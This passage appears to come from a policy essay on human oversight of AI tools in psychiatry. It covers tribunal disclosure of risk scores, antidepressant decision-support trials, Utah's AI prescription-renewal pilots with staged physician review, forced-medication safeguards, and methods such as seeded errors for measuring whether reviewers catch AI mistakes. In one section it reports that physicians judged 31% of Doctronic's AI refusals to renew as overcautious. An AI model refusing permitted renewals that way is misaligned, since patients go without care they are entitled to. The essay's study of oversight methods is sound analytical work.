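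If the psychiatrist had detained Paul and he had applied to the tribunal, he would first have needed to know that a program had flagged him. People often don't find out. According to The Independent, parents whose children's schools used monitoring software told the Associated Press that the schools had either not disclosed it or buried the disclosure in long technology forms. Clinicians should state in their tribunal reports whether they saw an AI output and when.

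The notice should be in writing. A mother whose teenage son was in an English psychiatric hospital under section 2 told CQC that staff explained his situation aloud, and that he would have understood it better on paper. A written notice could also help a patient be believed. In a second composite case by the writer who described the sepsis case, a woman on a locked ward objects to a camera in the room where she is changing her clothes, and her psychiatrist later describes her to the court as paranoid about cameras. A patient who tells a tribunal that a computer picked him out could also be described as paranoid unless he has a document that confirms it.

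Paul would also need the inputs, because he is one of the few people who know that the incident in his kitchen happened in 2017. A list of every predictor would be no use to him or his lawyer, so the hospital should pick out the few entries that raised the score most and supply the rest on request. If an entry contains something a relative said in confidence, the lawyer might see it even if Paul can't.

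Correcting the record through ordinary channels would take too long to help the patient at the first hearing. American health providers generally have 60 days to answer a request to amend a record. *Psychiatric Risk Governance Across Jurisdictions* says that the first court hearing after an emergency hold is within five to seven days. Virginia's judges must consider "any health records available", according to the Code of Virginia's *37.2-817*, so a disputed entry can reach the court before anyone has corrected it. The judge or tribunal must therefore be able to disregard the entry at the hearing.

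The error rates should come from the same hospital and cut-off. If Paul's hospital had the Danish model's record, his lawyer could point out that most flags were false alarms. Error rates also help counter a common misreading of scores. Gooding and Maker quote the criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat, who warns that practitioners tend to see someone with a high score as a high-risk person, when the score means only that he shares characteristics with a high-risk group. The hospital should also have to tell Paul whether the error rates differ for patients like him, or that it doesn't know.

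Few patients in a crisis could use this information without help. The Code of Virginia gives them a lawyer and lets them present an independent evaluation and expert witnesses, testify and appeal. These rights help little if the lawyer does not use them. In the hearings that Parry and colleagues observed, lawyers did not confer with their clients in 46% of first hearings and 82% of renewals. Patients in England can also have an independent advocate, but only if they hear about the service. One advocate told CQC's inspectors about receiving no patient referrals from staff on the ward they were inspecting.

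Some patients give up their hearing. *A Proposal for the Capacity to Stipulate to Civil Commitment* (Zhong, Moreno and Wasser, 2023) reviewed the statutes of all 50 US states and found that many let patients waive their right to contest commitment without requiring the capacity to make that decision. The judge may then order commitment after a brief hearing with no testimony, or with no hearing at all. Some patients agree because they believe, often wrongly, that it is the quickest way out of hospital. In an Indiana case, a lawyer who had never met his client waived the man's right to attend after being told he was agitated. The state's supreme court later cancelled the commitment. No one will question an AI output in a hearing like that, however much the hospital has disclosed.

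Lederer's *Not So Civil Commitment* (2022) proposes that states define the duties of commitment lawyers in law, hold a hearing within 72 hours of confinement, and have community mental health boards monitor the process. Where a hospital uses risk tools, those duties could include asking for the output and the entries it was based on.

Finally, the tribunal must be free to set the output aside. MHRTW (2025), the annual report of the Mental Health Review Tribunal for Wales, explains that the burden of proof is on those who want to keep a patient detained, not on the patient. The evidence is mainly clinical and social reports, which the tribunal tests orally with the patient present. A tribunal could apply this burden to software by leaving out the score and every entry that depends on it, then asking whether the remaining evidence proves the case for detention. For Paul, that evidence would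 be his relapse, his refusal to drink and whatever happened when someone offered him treatment at home.

A 15-minute hearing may be too short for an argument about error rates, which might also leave too little time for the patient's own account. A standard one-page sheet for each tool would save time, and most disputes would probably be about a fact that takes a minute to settle, such as the date of a police visit. If 15 minutes is still too short, it was probably too short before the software was introduced.

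A tribunal can do much less about very short holds. A child in Polk County could be involuntarily examined and sent home before a judge considered the case, leaving no detention to reverse. The chart entry would remain, so the useful remedy for that child is a note beside it stating that a software alert started the episode and what the examination found.

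## Reviewing medication changes, from consent to compulsion

Checking a recommended drug differs from checking a recommended detention. An English tribunal can discharge a patient but can't change the prescription. Clinicians choose the drugs, usually with the patient's agreement.

Detention is close to a yes-or-no question, but several drugs may suit the same patient. For a first episode of depression, a doctor could reasonably choose sertraline, escitalopram or mirtazapine, and nobody can say in advance which will work best. So a reviewer who prefers a different drug from the one recommended has not necessarily found an error. Other recommendations are plainly wrong, such as a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes, or valproate for a pregnant woman with depression. It makes sense to rule those out first and then discuss the remaining options with the patient.

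Antidepressants usually take weeks to work, so much of the review happens after the prescription. The doctor can measure symptoms after a fortnight, adjust the dose, and switch drugs if nothing has changed after a month or two. A wrongly detained patient, by contrast, can't get the lost days back. Because antidepressants act slowly, though, an unsuitable one may go unnoticed for weeks. A patient who improves might also have recovered without the drug, so one good result is weak evidence that the recommendation was right.

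A consenting patient is a second check on the software. She can refuse a drug, stop taking it, or ask for a different one if it makes her gain weight. She knows things about her body that no record contains. But she may stop a drug that would have helped, and she can't feel some harms, such as a change in heart rhythm, until they are serious.

### Two trials with depressed outpatients

PETRUSHKA is a machine learning program that suggests three antidepressants for a patient. Andrea Cipriani and colleagues published a randomised trial of the program in *JAMA* in March 2026, which Psychiatric News Alert summarises in *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026). The trial included 540 adults with major depression in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. The program uses the patient's symptoms, medical conditions, earlier antidepressants, childhood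 maltreatment and preferences, so patients influenced the recommendation before a doctor saw it.

After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their medication, compared with 27% in usual care. The effect on symptoms is less clear. Patients' own ratings of depression and anxiety did not differ at eight weeks but favoured PETRUSHKA at 24 weeks (7.1 against 9.2 on a 27-point depression scale). Patients knew whether the program had helped to choose their drug, which may have influenced their ratings. Assessors who did not know this found no significant difference at either point, and much of the data on these secondary outcomes was missing.

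The PETRUSHKA program clearly changed what doctors prescribed. In usual care, 52% of patients got sertraline, followed by citalopram (15%) and fluoxetine (9%). In the PETRUSHKA group, the leading drugs were mirtazapine (29%), escitalopram (28%) and vortioxetine (24%). These shares don't show how often a doctor or patient turned down all three suggestions, or whether they were right to. The program helped more in Brazil and the United Kingdom, where the researchers tested it in primary care, than in Canadian psychiatric clinics. The researchers suggest this is because psychiatrists already know a wider range of antidepressants and tailor them better than primary care doctors do.

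The other trial gives more detail on what clinicians did with the software. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025), Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues randomly assigned 47 clinicians at nine Canadian and American sites to work with or without a decision-support system. Both groups received training in the treatment guidelines and saw their patients' symptom questionnaires. Clinicians with the system also had a step-by-step version of the guidelines and an AI model that estimated the patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. The system ranked these options, but clinicians could prescribe whatever they liked.

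Of the 42 patients analysed in the group with the system, 12 (28.6%) were in remission when they left the study, compared with none of 19 in the control group. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if two control patients had reached remission. The researchers would have expected about that many, a rate of roughly 10%, and at that rate a group of 19 would have no remissions about one time in seven. The analysis also treated patients as independent, although some shared a clinician. The trial ended early for lack of money, and many of its researchers worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, the company behind the system.

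The usage figures also raise doubts about whether the AI caused the improvement. At the first treatment visit, 67% of clinicians in the active group opened the AI's results. At the second visit 7% did, and almost nobody did after that, because the researchers designed the model only for the first choice of drug. Clinicians used the guideline module more consistently, with 80% opening it at the second visit and 47% at the last. The improvement, if it was real, may have come from regular reminders to measure symptoms and adjust treatment. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the system's parts. The model also tended to rank escitalopram first, and the researchers counted how often clinicians looked at the ranking but not how often they followed it.

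Both trials therefore measured how patients fared with the software and the clinician together. Neither included deliberately wrong recommendations, as Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant experiment did, or compared clinicians' responses to advice for and against treatment, as Ryan and colleagues did. A good average result is a reason to use the software, but it doesn't show that the clinician would have caught a bad recommendation.

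### Utah's staged review

In these trials a clinician wrote every prescription, whereas Utah is testing what happens when the clinician gradually stops checking. A state office can suspend certain rules for a company for a year while it collects evidence, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. The office has made such agreements with several companies, including Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates the Legion agreement to mid-March 2026.

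Legion's AI may only renew a clinician's existing prescription. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, also lists lithium, valproate and any drug that requires blood tests or heart monitoring as excluded. The article names five permitted drugs: fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, extended-release venlafaxine and duloxetine. These may be only examples, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the shortest drug list in its pilots has roughly 20 drugs.

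Patients must opt in, prove their identity and be stable. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that anyone with a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year is ineligible. A case goes to a clinician if the patient requests it or shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

The review has three stages. A physician checks each of the first 250 requests before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and the pilot can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. Physicians check the next 1,000 requests after the prescription has reached the pharmacy, and the required agreement rises to more than 99%. From then on, they check a random 5% to 10% of requests each month.

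No source yet reports that Legion has renewed a prescription this way. On 2 December, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that the company planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year. If the 12 months run from signing, as they appear to in another of Utah's pilots, Legion will have about three months left when it starts and will probably need an extension.

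### What 250 renewals can establish

An agreement rate above 98% allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, because five would make it exactly 98%. Four disagreements are 1.6% of the sample, but the true disagreement rate could be quite different. The table shows how likely a tool is to pass at different true rates, assuming the requests are independent.

| True rate of disagreement | Disagreements expected in 250 | Chance of four or fewer |
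|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 4% | 10 | 3% |

If doctors would disagree with a tool 3% of the time in the long run, it therefore has about a one in eight chance of passing. If Legion's reviewers record four disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate will run from about 0.4% to 4%. At the upper end, doctors would object to about 400 of every 10,000 renewals, double the limit the threshold seems to set.

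The second stage estimates the disagreement rate more precisely. The rule allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%. But the patients already have their prescriptions by then, so getting the extra precision exposes them to risk.

Disagreements also vary in importance. A doctor may object because the AI failed to ask about a minor side effect or because it missed suicidal thoughts. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 500. There is about a 60% chance that the first 250 requests will contain no such mistake. If a software update introduces the same fault later, when doctors check only 5% of renewals, they will see on average one example in every 10,000 renewals, after about 20 patients have been affected.

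Another Utah pilot handles this better. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose and treat mild acne, and in the first stage two physicians must independently approve each prescription. The agreement threshold is lower, at 95%, but the company must also show that the AI never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should have blocked the prescription. Counting dangerous errors separately prevents hundreds of easy renewals from hiding them.

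### Doctronic's first results

Utah's first prescription pilot, which the AI health company Doctronic launched in January 2026, has already produced data. It covered 192 drugs for conditions from asthma to high blood pressure, including common antidepressants such as sertraline, bupropion and nortriptyline. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the AI to check the drug and dose against a pharmacy database and ask about side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the treatment is working. The agreement uses the same three stages as the Legion agreement. Physicians judge whether the renewal is appropriate and whether the AI took an accurate history.

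Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months, when Doctronic's own physicians reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Either the first or the second found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians thought 31% of the AI's refusals to renew were overcautious.

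Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's threshold. The 97% figure is also biased in the AI's favor, because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could add approvals but not remove any. A fairer test would also send a random sample of the approved renewals to a second physician who did not know the first's decision.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, takes a more favourable view, noting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible comparison where several decisions may be reasonable, but it makes Legion's 98% threshold look odd. If two careful doctors agree on only about nine in ten renewals, an AI could hardly reach 98% agreement with reviewers who judge each case independently. Legion might then need a second physician to resolve disagreements, or its reviewers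 might feel pressure to approve. A high agreement rate can also mislead for other reasons.

The AI has also completed fewer renewals than these percentages might suggest. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing data that the radio station KUER published in October, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update, about three months into the pilot, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and that the disagreements it had seen carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

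The state has since tightened the agreement. Originally, Doctronic could have left the first stage after 250 renewals in total, little more than one for each drug on its list. A problem with antidepressant renewals could have gone unnoticed among the many renewals for blood pressure tablets. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 renewals. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

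### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and look for side effects and new interactions. It warned that without this reassessment, people could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

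The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that the AI's questions were like those a clinician would ask, and that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

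The state's main reason answers only part of the objection. Physicians reviewed every renewal in April, but the pilot is meant to reach a stage where they don't, and that worried the board. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that members were effectively told they had no say. The same report, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), found that the five-member panel overseeing the programme included no doctors. The board has since formed a working group that meets the AI office regularly.

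The board's standard may also be higher than ordinary practice. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects every time might be safer than a doctor who clicks through a queue of requests. The pilot doesn't test this, because it has no control group of ordinary renewals. The board's case is stronger for psychiatric drugs, because a patient with depression may say that everything is fine when it isn't, and a psychiatrist who knows her might notice from her voice or appearance.

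Someone also has to answer for renewals that no doctor has read. According to the FAQ, each carries the name and licence number of a physician, who either approves it directly or sets the protocol the AI follows. In the third stage, that physician will not have seen most of the prescriptions issued in their name. Patients keep their right to sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance or pay claims themselves. Still, this is close to the arrangement Ben Green warned about, in which the human reviewer serves mainly as someone to blame.

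### Forced medication in England

Every safeguard in Utah is designed for patients who want the drug. A patient medicated by force cannot opt out, ask for a different drug or quietly stop taking it, so the law has to provide another check.

In England the *Mental Health Act 1983* allows clinicians to treat most detained patients for mental disorder without their consent. For the first three months of medication, the clinician in charge can decide alone. After that, if the patient refuses or lacks the capacity to consent, the clinician generally needs a certificate from a second opinion appointed doctor (SOAD), an independent psychiatrist whom the Care Quality Commission (CQC) appoints. Urgent treatment is exempt. The *Mental Health Act 2025* will shorten the three months to two once the relevant provisions take effect.

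The SOAD sees the patient and the records, and must consult two other people involved in the patient's treatment, one a nurse and the other neither a nurse nor a doctor. This is a useful safeguard against misleading AI output, because a nurse who sees the patient every day may have noticed tremor or drowsiness that never reached the software. In *Wilkinson* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that SOADs must decide for themselves whether the treatment should be given, not just whether a reasonable doctor might propose it. In *Wooder* (2002), it required SOADs to give reasons for overriding a capable patient's refusal.

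Second opinion appointed doctors (SOADs) approve most plans as proposed and change a minority, for instance by lowering a maximum dose or removing a drug. Like a tribunal's discharge rate, the proportion they change doesn't show how carefully they review, especially since several plans may be reasonable for the same patient.

The system has two gaps where AI recommendations could pass with little scrutiny. During the first three months, when clinicians often try several drugs on a newly detained patient, nobody outside the treating team has to approve a change. Later, a certificate commonly authorises classes of drugs up to a maximum dose, so the clinician can switch to another drug in the same class without a new opinion. The SOAD might never learn that software had recommended the switch. A hospital could close both gaps by asking for a second opinion whenever an AI recommendation leads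 to a new drug or a higher dose against the patient's wishes.

### Harper and Sell

The U.S. Supreme Court has set separate standards for prisoners and for defendants awaiting trial. Walter Harper, a prisoner in Washington State, took antipsychotics voluntarily and then refused them. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Court held that a prison may medicate an inmate with a serious mental illness against his will if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest.

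Washington State let a committee, rather than a judge, decide whether to medicate an inmate against his will. The committee consisted of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official, none of them currently involved in the inmate's diagnosis or treatment. It could approve medication only by a majority that included the psychiatrist. The inmate could attend, call witnesses and challenge the staff's evidence with help from a lay adviser. The Supreme Court found these procedures sufficient. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the members could not be impartial because they worked for the same institution. A shared AI summary would add to that problem, as it would for any reviewers who rely on the same record.

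*Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned Charles Sell, a dentist whom the courts had found unfit to stand trial for fraud. The government wanted to medicate him so it could try him. The Court allowed this only if an important government interest is at stake, the drugs are substantially likely to make the defendant fit for trial, and side effects are substantially unlikely to interfere with his defence. Less intrusive treatments must also be unlikely to achieve much the same result, and the drugs must be medically appropriate. The Court set aside the order to medicate Sell because the lower courts had not properly examined these questions.

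The decision helps show what a reviewer should ask about a drug recommendation. The Court noted that antipsychotics differ in their side effects and rates of success, so approving "antipsychotic medication" in general may not be enough. An AI like the one in AID-ME estimates the chance that symptoms will remit, but a judge applying *Sell* needs to know whether the defendant will be able to follow the trial and talk to his lawyer. A drug could relieve his delusions while leaving him too sedated to do either.

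The rules for ordinary psychiatric patients vary by state and aren't set by these rulings. In New York, for example, clinicians can medicate a patient over his objection only in an emergency or after a court finds that he lacks the capacity to decide about treatment.

### Which parts of staged review could carry over

Utah's pilots can provide some methods for reviewing forced medication, but little direct evidence. Legion excludes antipsychotics, lithium and anyone recently in a psychiatric hospital, which leaves out most of the drugs and patients involved in forced medication. Even a perfect record with stable patients on sertraline would not show how well an AI would recommend an antipsychotic injection for someone who refuses it.

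| Feature of Utah's pilots | Could it carry over to forced medication? |
|---|---|
| A published list of permitted drugs and excluded patients | Yes, but hospitals would need a new list and evidence for each drug on it |
| A physician checks each output before the patient gets the drug | Yes, permanently and not just for the first 250 |
| Two physicians judge each case independently, as in the Nolla pilot | Yes, and one should be from outside the treating team |
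| Separate counts of missed hard stops | Yes, for example for a past severe reaction to the drug |
| A return to full review after a serious failure | Only as a suspension of the tool, because full review would already apply |
| Fewer checks once agreement is high | No |
| The patient opts in and can ask for a human | No, because the patient has not agreed to the treatment |

The reduction in checks will be the hardest of these to give up. If doctors had agreed with a tool in 99% of 1,000 cases, a hospital short of psychiatrists could argue that checking every case wasted time that other patients needed. This is a fair argument for repeat prescriptions, but the legal question in forced medication is whether to override this patient's refusal, and that can't be settled by the agreement rate. A later check would also come too late for the patient, since doctors can't remove a drug once they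 have injected it, and the effects of a long-acting injection last for weeks.

Compulsory treatment removes the check that consent provides, but a reviewer can replace part of it by asking why the patient refuses. Patients who refuse a drug often have a reason, and the reason can be evidence against the recommendation. A man may refuse haloperidol because it once locked his neck in a painful spasm, a known side effect that a summary of his records might leave out. The reviewer should ask before opening the AI output and write down the answer in the patient's own words. If treatment goes ahead, someone should ask him about side effects before each further dose rather than wait for him to complain, because a patient who has been overruled may not expect anyone to listen.

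## Measuring whether the review works

A completed form shows that the reviewer followed the steps, but the hospital also needs to know how often reviewers stop a wrong AI output. The easiest figures to collect are the agreement rate (the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the AI output) and the override rate (the share in which it differs), but neither shows whether the decisions were right.

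### Why agreement and override rates can mislead

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. A final decision can be wrong because the reviewer let a wrong output through, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases, or because the reviewer overturned a right one, which happens in (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

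e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The override rate is ec + (1 − e)f, so very different reviewers can have the same rate. The table compares two hypothetical reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong (e = 10%).

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected (c) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
| Right outputs overturned (f) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 0 of 900 (0%) |
| All overrides | 48 (4.8%) | 48 (4.8%) |
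| Wrong final decisions | 88 (8.8%) | 52 (5.2%) |

Both reviewers agree with the software 95.2% of the time, but A makes 36 more wrong decisions. A reviewer could also reach 98% agreement by correcting every error when 2% of outputs are wrong, or by correcting only a fifth of the errors when 10% are wrong. None of her final decisions would be wrong in the first case, but 8% would be wrong in the second. An agreement threshold like the one in Utah's Legion pilot can't distinguish these cases.

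Overturning right outputs does more damage as a tool improves. Suppose a better tool gets only 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and Reviewer A works as before. She corrects 6 of the 20 but overturns about 20 of the 980 right ones. She ends with about 34 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if she had followed the tool every time.

The hospital should also compare the final error rate with the same clinicians' error rate without the software. Reviewer A's 8.8% is lower than the program's 10%, but if she would have been wrong in only 7% of cases on her own, using the program has made her decisions less accurate.

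*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes spotting a wrong output as a signal detection task, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to intervene. A reviewer who simply becomes more suspicious will intervene on less evidence, which tends to raise both c and f. Better training or information should raise c without raising f. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) suggests that training has inconsistent benefits for people who oversee automated systems, so a hospital can't assume its training has had this effect.

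The formula suits a yes-or-no recommendation, where overriding a wrong answer produces the right one. A doctor who rejects a poor drug may choose another poor drug, so for medication the hospital also has to judge the replacement. For a risk flag, the hospital must first define what counts as following it. It should also calculate c and f separately for outputs that favour detention and those that favour release, because a single error rate counts an unnecessary detention the same as a missed suicide risk.

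### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures c directly. The hospital deliberately introduces errors into some of the AI outputs in a set of cases, then counts how many the reviewers correct. The right outputs in the same set give an estimate of f. Because psychiatrists disagree about hard cases, the planted errors have to be unambiguous, such as a summary that includes another patient's overdose or a recommendation for a drug that once caused the patient a severe reaction.

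The test needs more cases than a hospital might expect. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate of c is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%. A small test is even less informative about f. Reviewers who overturn none of 50 correct outputs could still have a true f of nearly 6%, enough to add about five percentage points to the final error rate.

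The main demand is on clinicians' time. A psychiatrist who spends 15 minutes on each of 40 written cases needs ten hours, and somebody has to write the cases.

Reviewers can game the test by sharing the answers or by taking unusual care when they know a test is on. A hospital can game it by planting errors that nobody could miss. Both kinds of gaming are harder if an outside body writes the cases and spreads them through the year. A test with many planted errors may also overstate c. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the recommendations that one group could consult, which is efficient for a trial but could keep reviewers more alert than they would be on a ward. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring. The hospital should also use its own e in the formula, not the share of errors in the test.

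Planting errors in the cases of real patients facing detention or forced medication would be unethical. If the reviewer missed one, a patient could be detained because of an audit. A supervisor could step in before the reviewer signs, but by then the false information may have affected how the reviewer spoke to the patient. Audits can avoid this risk by using simulated patients or old cases with the identifying details removed.

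Real faults are another ethical source of evidence, because nobody has to plant an error. The records transfer that misdated Paul's police entry presumably affected other patients too, and the hospital has to trace them anyway. Once it has a list, it can count how many of their reviewers noticed the wrong date. If 40 of those patients had already had a review and 12 reviewers had questioned the entry, c for that kind of error would be about 30%.

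### Examining a sample of patients twice

Seeded errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that someone thought of in advance. To learn about the mistakes the software actually makes, the hospital can use blind second assessments, in which a second clinician examines a random sample of patients without knowing the AI output or the first clinician's decision. Unlike the second opinion in Paul's case, these assessments also cover patients about whom the reviewer and the software agreed, because the sample is random.

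The second clinician can be wrong too, and her errors distort the results more than one might expect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the second clinician judges 90% of cases correctly, whether or not the output is right. She will disagree with 90 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the right ones. If the hospital treats her as infallible, it will count all 180 as wrong. A perfect reviewer would override only 90 of those 180, and so would appear to have a c of 50%.

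A hospital can reduce this problem by sending disputed cases to a small panel that sees all the evidence but not the AI output. It should also measure how often two clinicians disagree when neither has seen the AI output. Only disagreement beyond that level, particularly if it leans towards the software's answer, suggests that the software is misleading reviewers.

Blind second assessments are expensive. A hospital that makes 1,000 decisions a year and repeats one in twenty needs 50 extra examinations. If 10% of outputs are wrong, only about five of the 50 will involve a wrong output, far too few to estimate c. To find more, the hospital can sample more heavily from cases where the reviewer's first judgement conflicted with the output, provided it also samples the rest and corrects for the uneven sampling. Even then, blind second assessment is better for estimating e and finding unexpected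 faults than for measuring c precisely.

This method is ethical with live patients if they can decline the extra interview and the hospital acts on the findings. A second clinician who thinks a detained patient should go home must tell the treating team at once, and the patient or his lawyer should be able to use her opinion. The second examination should follow soon after the first, because the patient may have improved by the next day.

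A hospital could game the sample by leaving out night shifts or by choosing second clinicians who rarely disagree with colleagues. It could also sample only detained patients and so miss people who were sent home partly because their score was falsely low. A computer should draw the sample from all assessments before anyone knows the result.

### Comparing the first judgement with the final one

If reviewers record their judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, the hospital can already tell how often the recommendation changes their minds and in which direction. Collecting these figures takes almost no extra work and adds no risk for the patient. Of the five methods, this is the easiest to apply to every case.

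The comparison can't show whether a change was an improvement, but combined with a seeded-error test, it can show why reviewers miss errors. Suppose that when the output is wrong, reviewers' first judgements are right 70% of the time, but they abandon a fifth of those right judgements after seeing the output. They will correct 56% of wrong outputs, plus any errors they notice later. In this example, clinicians' own mistakes cause more of the misses than deference to the software does, and changing the screen would do little about those mistakes.

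Reviewers can make the record unreliable by looking at the AI's output before recording their own answer, or by writing "unsure" so that no later answer counts as a change. Access logs will show early viewing, unless a colleague reads the output aloud. A sudden rise in "unsure" answers is a reason to talk to the reviewers but not to discipline them automatically, since some patients do leave a careful doctor unsure.

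### Time per case and the Cigna denials

Software can easily record how long a reviewer spends on each case. A very short time can show that nobody judged the case, but a long time is much weaker evidence that someone did, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else.

The best-documented example of rapid sign-off comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system the American insurer Cigna uses to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments it accepts for that diagnosis. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

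Cigna's internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. In a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Simple matching software may not count as AI, but it raises the same question of whether a doctor's signature reflects a medical judgement.

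Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal district court let part of the case proceed. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

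At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that the system had not handled their bills. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated the federal law on employee benefits.

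The case has not reached trial. Another plaintiff withdrew on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. The later *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes 29 October as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class and lists an existing trial date of 30 November 2027. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) tracks a similar suit under way in Connecticut.

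The Cigna case is a useful warning about what managers do with timing data, although denying payment for a blood test is far less serious than detaining someone, and English detention law would not allow batch approval. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her…* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former medical director, says her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. She was finding errors in files that nurses had prepared, including one that named a newborn's mother as the patient. Correcting that mistake almost certainly prevented a wrongful denial. Her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

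Day's care would have looked like poor performance on a chart of time per case. A hospital should therefore use review times only to find reviews that were too short to be real, and should keep those times out of staff appraisals. A minimum time is also easy to game, since a reviewer can wait until it has passed. When a review looks too short, someone should read what the reviewer wrote about the patient.

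### Results for different groups of patients

An overall c can hide large differences between patient groups. Suppose 75 of 100 wrong outputs concern White patients and 25 concern Black patients, and reviewers correct 45 of the 75 and 5 of the 25. The overall c is 50%, but c is 60% for White patients and 20% for Black patients. This gap can exist even if override rates are equal, because reviewers might override equally often in both groups but correct errors in one and overturn correct outputs in the other.

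Small numbers make these comparisons difficult. The 95% confidence interval for 5 of 25 runs from about 9% to 39%, and many hospitals will have far fewer cases. Hospitals using the same tool can pool their results. Researchers can also use simulated cases that differ only in the patient's race or religion, as Adam and colleagues did, to see whether reviewers respond differently to the same wrong output.

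Counting results by ethnic group is ethical with real patients if the hospital protects their privacy, and it takes little extra work where staff already record ethnicity reliably. A hospital can hide differences between groups by merging them into a category such as "non-White" or by leaving ethnicity blank, so it should report how many records don't include ethnicity.

### The outcome nobody sees

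Patient outcomes are a poor measure of whether the review works, because once a hospital detains someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done at home. If a detained patient harms no one, the detention may have prevented the harm, or the patient may never have been dangerous. The two cases look the same in the records, so a wrong detention rarely shows up as an error.

Suppose two doctors each assess 100 people, ten of whom would seriously harm themselves or someone else if released, and assume that detention always prevents the harm. The first doctor detains all 100. The second detains 20, including eight of the ten. The hospital sees no serious harm among the first doctor's patients and two cases among the second's. If it rewarded doctors for these visible outcomes, it would favor the first doctor and so encourage detention, even though she detained 90 people needlessly and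 the second doctor only 12.

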